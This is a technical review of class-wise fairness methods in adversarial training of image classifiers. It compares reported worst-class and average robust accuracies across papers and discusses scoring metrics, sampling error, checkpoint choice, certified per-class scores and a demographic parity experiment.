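Zhang and colleagues probably copied the CFA results in the table from an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues. They report eight accuracies for CFA, including worst-class clean accuracy, which the table omits. All eight match, to one decimal, the five-run means that Wei and colleagues had published a year earlier, and a new training run would almost never match all eight. Wei and colleagues' own TRADES baseline was 48.3% on average and 21.7% on the worst class. CFA improved on that baseline by 4.8 points on the worst class and 1.8 points on average, compared with the gains of 5.8 and 1.1 points calculated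 from the table.

### Two combined scores with the same ranking

To compare methods that trade average accuracy for worst-class accuracy, Li and Liu combine the two changes in one score:

$$\rho = \frac{W' - W}{W} - \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

W and A are the baseline's worst-class and average accuracy, and W′ and A′ are the new method's. For FAAL with TRADES, the relative gain in worst-class accuracy is 12.9/20.7 = 0.62 and the relative loss in average accuracy is 0.6/49.1 = 0.01, so the score is 0.61.

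The fairness elasticity coefficient of Zhi and colleagues equals e^ρ, so it ranks methods that share a baseline in the same order as ρ. A third option is to add the two accuracies, as Wei and colleagues do when they choose a checkpoint.

| Training | Li and Liu's score | Elasticity coefficient | Sum of average and worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0 | 1 | 69.8 |
| CFA with TRADES | 0.30 | 1.35 | 76.6 |
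| WAT | 0.42 | 1.53 | 76.9 |
| FAAL with TRADES | 0.61 | 1.84 | 82.1 |

WAT does much better than CFA on the first two measures and matches it on the third. The relative scores give more weight to gains on the worst class because its baseline accuracy is low. With TRADES as the baseline, a one-point gain in worst-class accuracy counts as much as a 2.4-point gain in average accuracy.

This exchange rate can favor a method that loses more average accuracy than it gains on the worst class. In Li and Liu's tests, the class weights of Benz and colleagues gained 7.5 points on the worst class and lost 8.3 on average, while FRL gained 4.4 and lost 2.7. The class weights still scored higher, 0.175 against 0.147. Adding the two accuracies instead gives 72.0 for FRL, 70.3 for plain TRADES and 69.5 for the class weights. Neither exchange rate is right in general, because worst-class accuracy matters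 most if an attacker can choose which class to attack, while average accuracy matters most if attacks fall on all classes equally.

Both relative scores also depend heavily on the baseline. Zhi and colleagues report a coefficient of 3.24 for CODAT on STL-10 relative to PGD training, which had a worst-class accuracy of 5.8%. Relative to TRADES, which had 9.0% in the same table, the coefficient would be 1.38. CFA's score falls from 0.30 to 0.10 when the baseline is Wei and colleagues' TRADES network with weight averaging.

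### WAT in five laboratories

The table compares CIFAR-10 results from several groups that re-tested WAT on a ResNet-18 or PreAct-ResNet18. All used AutoAttack except Lee and colleagues, who used Adaptive Auto Attack.

| Test | TRADES, average / worst class (%) | WAT, average / worst class (%) | Worst-class gain (points) | Li and Liu's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | 48.6 / 21.7 | 46.0 / 30.1 | 8.4 | 0.33 |
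| Zhang and colleagues | 49.1 / 20.7 | 46.2 / 30.7 | 10.0 | 0.42 |
| Zhi and colleagues | 49.5 / 24.5 | 46.8 / 30.9 | 6.4 | 0.21 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 48.2 / 25.9 | 46.0 / 29.5 | 3.6 | 0.09 |
| Lee and colleagues | 49.8 / 21.3 | 46.3 / 28.6 | 7.3 | 0.27 |

WAT's worst-class accuracy is reproducible, with figures that span only 2.3 points. The figures for TRADES vary more than twice as much, so WAT's measured gain over TRADES ranges from 3.6 to 10.0 points. Much of the disagreement about how well WAT works comes from differing figures for TRADES on its weakest class.

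Zhao and colleagues also tested CFA and DAFA on the ResNet-18. CFA reached 50.4% on average and 26.7% on the worst class, close to the original result. DAFA reached 48.1% and 29.0%, slightly below what Lee and colleagues found. Against this strong TRADES baseline, the worst-class gain shrank to 0.8 points for CFA and 3.1 for DAFA, although DAFA's average barely fell.

The ranking of WAT and DAFA changed with the architecture. On MobileNet-v2, DAFA had higher average accuracy (45.4% against 42.7%) and worst-class accuracy (28.0% against 27.3%). Zhao and colleagues' CFA figures for that network probably contain an error, because average accuracy is higher under AutoAttack (50.7%) than under the usually weaker C&W attack (48.6%).

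FAAL has less independent support. Its 33.6% comes from Zhang and colleagues' own test, and Zhi and colleagues left it out of their re-tests.

### A thousand images per class

Even a perfectly repeatable training method would leave some uncertainty, because a test set is only a sample. If a network's true robust accuracy on a class is p, the standard error of the accuracy measured on n images is

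$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so an accuracy of 30% on one class has a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95% margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. The average accuracy is measured on all 10,000 images, so its standard error is only about 0.5 points.

FAAL's 12.9-point gain over TRADES is far larger than this error, but its 2.9-point lead over WAT is not. If the tests of FAAL and WAT were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points. Testing both networks on the same images can reduce it. If they had the same weakest class and gave different results on 200 of its 1,000 images, the standard error would be 1.4 points, about half the lead. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the networks disagree.

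Taking the minimum over classes biases the measured worst-class accuracy slightly downward. If two classes both have a true accuracy of 30%, the lower of their measured scores will average about 29.2%. The bias grows with the number of classes near the bottom, so the measured minimum slightly understates how well the fairer methods protect their weakest class.

### Runs, checkpoints and averaging

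Repeated training runs measure a different error, the variation between trained networks. In Wei and colleagues' five runs, worst-class accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points for CFA with TRADES and 2.0 for FRL. CFA's mean was 1.1 points higher, but the standard error of that difference was about 0.9, so the runs do not show which method is better for the worst class. CFA's 4.2-point lead in average accuracy is clear. Zhang and colleagues, Li and Liu, and Zhi and colleagues give single figures in their main tables, with no measure of variation between runs.

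The choice of checkpoint can change how the remedies rank. Wei and colleagues report AutoAttack results for two checkpoints: the one with the highest sum of average and worst-class robustness, and the last one.

| Training | Best checkpoint, average / worst class (%) | Last checkpoint, average / worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.3 / 21.7 | 46.9 / 18.5 |
| TRADES with EMA | 49.7 / 24.2 | 48.3 / 20.7 |
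| CFA with TRADES | 50.1 / 26.5 | 49.3 / 21.5 |
| FRL | 45.9 / 25.4 | 44.7 / 23.1 |
| FRL with EMA | 46.1 / 25.6 | 44.9 / 24.5 |

CFA has the highest worst-class accuracy at the best checkpoint, but both versions of FRL surpass it at the last checkpoint. CFA's advantage over TRADES with weight averaging also shrinks, from 2.3 to 0.8 points. This decline probably explains why Medi and colleagues, who tested the last checkpoint, measured only 21.3% for CFA. But Lee and colleagues got 27.6% from late checkpoints, so the decline is not inevitable.

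Choosing a checkpoint by its worst-class score on the test images inflates that score. Lee and colleagues found variation of about 1.2 points under TRADES. With that much variation, the best of ten checkpoints would on average score about 1.8 points above a typical one.

The inflation is greatest for networks without weight averaging. Wei and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy under PGD training often differed by nearly 10 points between neighbouring checkpoints, but by less than 1 point with their filtered averaging. Choosing checkpoints by worst-class accuracy therefore helps a plain baseline most and makes a remedy's gain look smaller. Choosing by average accuracy can make the gain look larger, because it may keep a checkpoint where the baseline's worst-class accuracy happens to be low. Zhao and colleagues chose by the mean of average and worst-class accuracy, which may be why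 their TRADES network had the highest worst-class accuracy of the five.

Zhang and colleagues report their "best results" but do not explain which images they used to choose them. Their PGD baseline scores 12.9% on the worst class, well below the 20.1% that Wei and colleagues measured at their best checkpoint and the 15.5% at their last. FAAL's 20.8-point gain with PGD training is therefore probably overstated.

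Weight averaging also complicates the comparison between FAAL and WAT. Zhang and colleagues introduced averaging and class weights for FAAL at epoch 100 of 200, and do not mention using averaging for WAT or TRADES. If averaging helped FAAL as much as it helped TRADES in Wei and colleagues' tests, FAAL without it would have scored about 31.1% on the worst class and 47.1% on average, only slightly above WAT. The effects of averaging and FAAL may not simply add up, but most of FAAL's lead over WAT could come from averaging. AWP causes the same problem for the fine-tuned networks, so their results with AWP should not be ranked alongside those of networks trained without it.

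### CIFAR-100 and the limits of a single worst class

Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results for a ResNet-18 show how little the worst class can reveal with only 100 test images per class.

| Training | Clean, average (%) | Robust, average (%) | Worst class, images still correct under AutoAttack (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.6 | 23.6 | 1 |
| TRADES, then FRL | 52.6 | 21.1 | 2 |
| TRADES, then FAAL with TRADES loss | 55.0 | 22.7 | 2 |
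| CFA with TRADES | 55.6 | 24.6 | 2 |
| WAT | 54.0 | 22.9 | 3 |
| FAAL with PGD | 56.8 | 21.9 | 3 |
| FAAL with TRADES | 55.9 | 23.6 | 3 |

The TRADES row matches Li and Liu's to the last decimal, so it too seems to come from the earlier paper.

In the worst class, the best methods classify only two more images correctly than TRADES. A class with a true robust accuracy of 2% would score 1% or less in about 40% of test sets of this size, and 3% or more in about 32%. When Zhi and colleagues re-tested WAT, it classified one image in the worst class correctly, not three.

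The relative scores make these differences look like large gains. Li and Liu's score is 2.00 for FAAL with TRADES, 1.97 for WAT and 1.04 for CFA, all far above the same methods' scores on CIFAR-10. Going from one correct image to two adds a full point to the score, enough to offset losing all average robust accuracy.

The class gap is misleading here too. Suppose a network had a true robust accuracy of 24% on every class. With 100 classes and 100 images in each, chance alone would bring the lowest measured score down to about 14%, so a fair network would appear to have a class gap of about 10 points. The average over the weakest tenth of classes, which Zhao and colleagues and Medi and colleagues use, is steadier because it draws on 1,000 images. It is still somewhat biased if the same images are used to pick the weakest classes.

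### Larger networks and other datasets

On the larger WRN-34-10, WAT's worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 again varied less between tests than that of its baseline, TRADES. WAT scored 30.7% in Li and Liu's test and 30.3% in Zhi and colleagues', while TRADES scored 20.9% and 27.7%. WAT's gain was therefore 9.8 points in the first test but 2.6 in the second.

Zhi and colleagues also ran several methods on SVHN and STL-10 with a ResNet-18. The table gives average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack.

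| Training | SVHN, average / worst class (%) | STL-10, average / worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.3 / 31.9 | 33.9 / 5.8 |
| TRADES | 50.5 / 29.5 | 34.7 / 9.0 |
| FRL | 47.0 / 33.2 | 31.6 / 10.5 |
| BAT | 24.6 / 15.8 | 22.0 / 3.9 |
| CFOL | 37.0 / 27.6 | 23.0 / 6.1 |
| WAT | 47.0 / 33.3 | 29.7 / 11.6 |
| CODAT | 46.3 / 38.6 | 29.5 / 13.3 |

Methods that did well on CIFAR-10 did not reliably do well on other datasets. On SVHN, FRL and WAT raised worst-class accuracy only 1.3 points above that of PGD training, and BAT and CFOL did much worse than PGD training in both columns. On STL-10, CFOL's average was almost 11 points below that of PGD training, whereas Pethick and colleagues had found a slight improvement under PGD attack. Zhi and colleagues list only one setting for CFOL, the one Pethick and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which may not suit the other datasets. CODAT had the highest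 worst-class accuracy on both datasets, but the comparison comes from the paper that proposed it.

Measurement would be even harder on ImageNet, where the evaluation set has 50 images per class and one image therefore moves a class's score by 2 points. Tian and colleagues found an 80-point difference between ImageNet classes in a plot of 12 chosen at random, and the full set of 1,000 may contain a larger one.

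### Certified scores by class

Shah and colleagues measure robustness without using attacks. For each image, they subtract the network's highest probability for a wrong class from its probability for the right one, replace negative results with zero, and multiply by about 1.25. The result is a lower bound on the total change to the image needed to alter the network's answer. Their GF-Score averages these bounds for each output class, such as cat or truck. Like the training methods, it concerns classes rather than demographic groups.

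The score is a way to audit finished networks. Shah and colleagues audited 17 CIFAR-10 models, including some trained with standard adversarial training, AWP and synthetic data, but none trained with the class-specific methods compared here. The score therefore cannot yet be used to confirm or correct the AutoAttack rankings.

The gap between a model's best and worst classes is not enough by itself to compare models. Of the audited models, Augustin2020 had the widest gap (0.43) and Wu2020 the narrowest (0.11), but the weakest class of Augustin2020 scored 0.22, higher than the strongest class of Wu2020, at 0.16. However, RobustBench lists similar robust accuracies for the two models (72.9% and 73.7%), so Wu2020 may score low mainly because it assigns less extreme probabilities.

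Shah and colleagues also bound the sampling error in the scores. With 1,000 images per class, the bound is 0.07 for each CIFAR-10 class and 0.14 for the range between best and worst, which is more than Wu2020's whole range. For ImageNet, with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, the same formula gives about 0.8 for the range, while the five models they tested differ by only 0.1. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual errors are probably smaller, but the ImageNet bound is too large to support ranking the models by fairness.

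### Parity between groups of people

Fairness between demographic groups is a separate problem, although the training methods can look alike. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained classifiers to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They limited the difference between the average predictions for men and women during adversarial training:

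$$\big(\bar p_{\text{men}} - \bar p_{\text{women}}\big)^2 \le \tau$$

Here p̄ is the average predicted probability of a high income on attacked training examples. A limit of τ = 0.015 allows a difference of about 12 percentage points. As in FRL, a multiplier penalizes the network while it exceeds the limit.

The attack could change six numerical entries, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives results under this attack, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on high and low earners. The prediction gap is the share of men predicted to have a high income minus the share of women. The last column gives the same gap among people who actually have a high income.

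| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy (%) | Prediction gap (points) | Gap among high earners (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 64.1 | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Logistic regression | PGD | 71.9 | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Logistic regression | PGD with budget | 67.3 | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Small neural network | Ordinary | 62.8 | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Small neural network | PGD | 74.2 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
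| Small neural network | PGD with budget | 71.1 | 9.6 | −9.8 |

The budget roughly halved the prediction gap and lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points compared with PGD training. It also reversed the average gap among high earners, so the classifiers recognised high-earning women more often than high-earning men. For logistic regression the reversed gap is smaller than its standard deviation between runs (5.1 points), but for the neural network it is about twice as large.

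Most of the narrowing came from fewer high-income predictions for men. With logistic regression on unattacked data, the share of men predicted to have high incomes fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by only 1.0. This resembles narrowing the class gap by making a classifier worse on the easy classes, which can be revealed by looking at the average and worst-class results together. Rivas and Frank argue that a single fairness measure is not enough here either, and that an audit should report each group's rates.

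Their experiment does not show how much adversarial training itself affects the drop in performance that comes with parity, because they did not apply the same budget to ordinary training. The training attack was also weaker than the test attack, since its ten steps of 0.01 from the original data could change an entry by at most 0.1.
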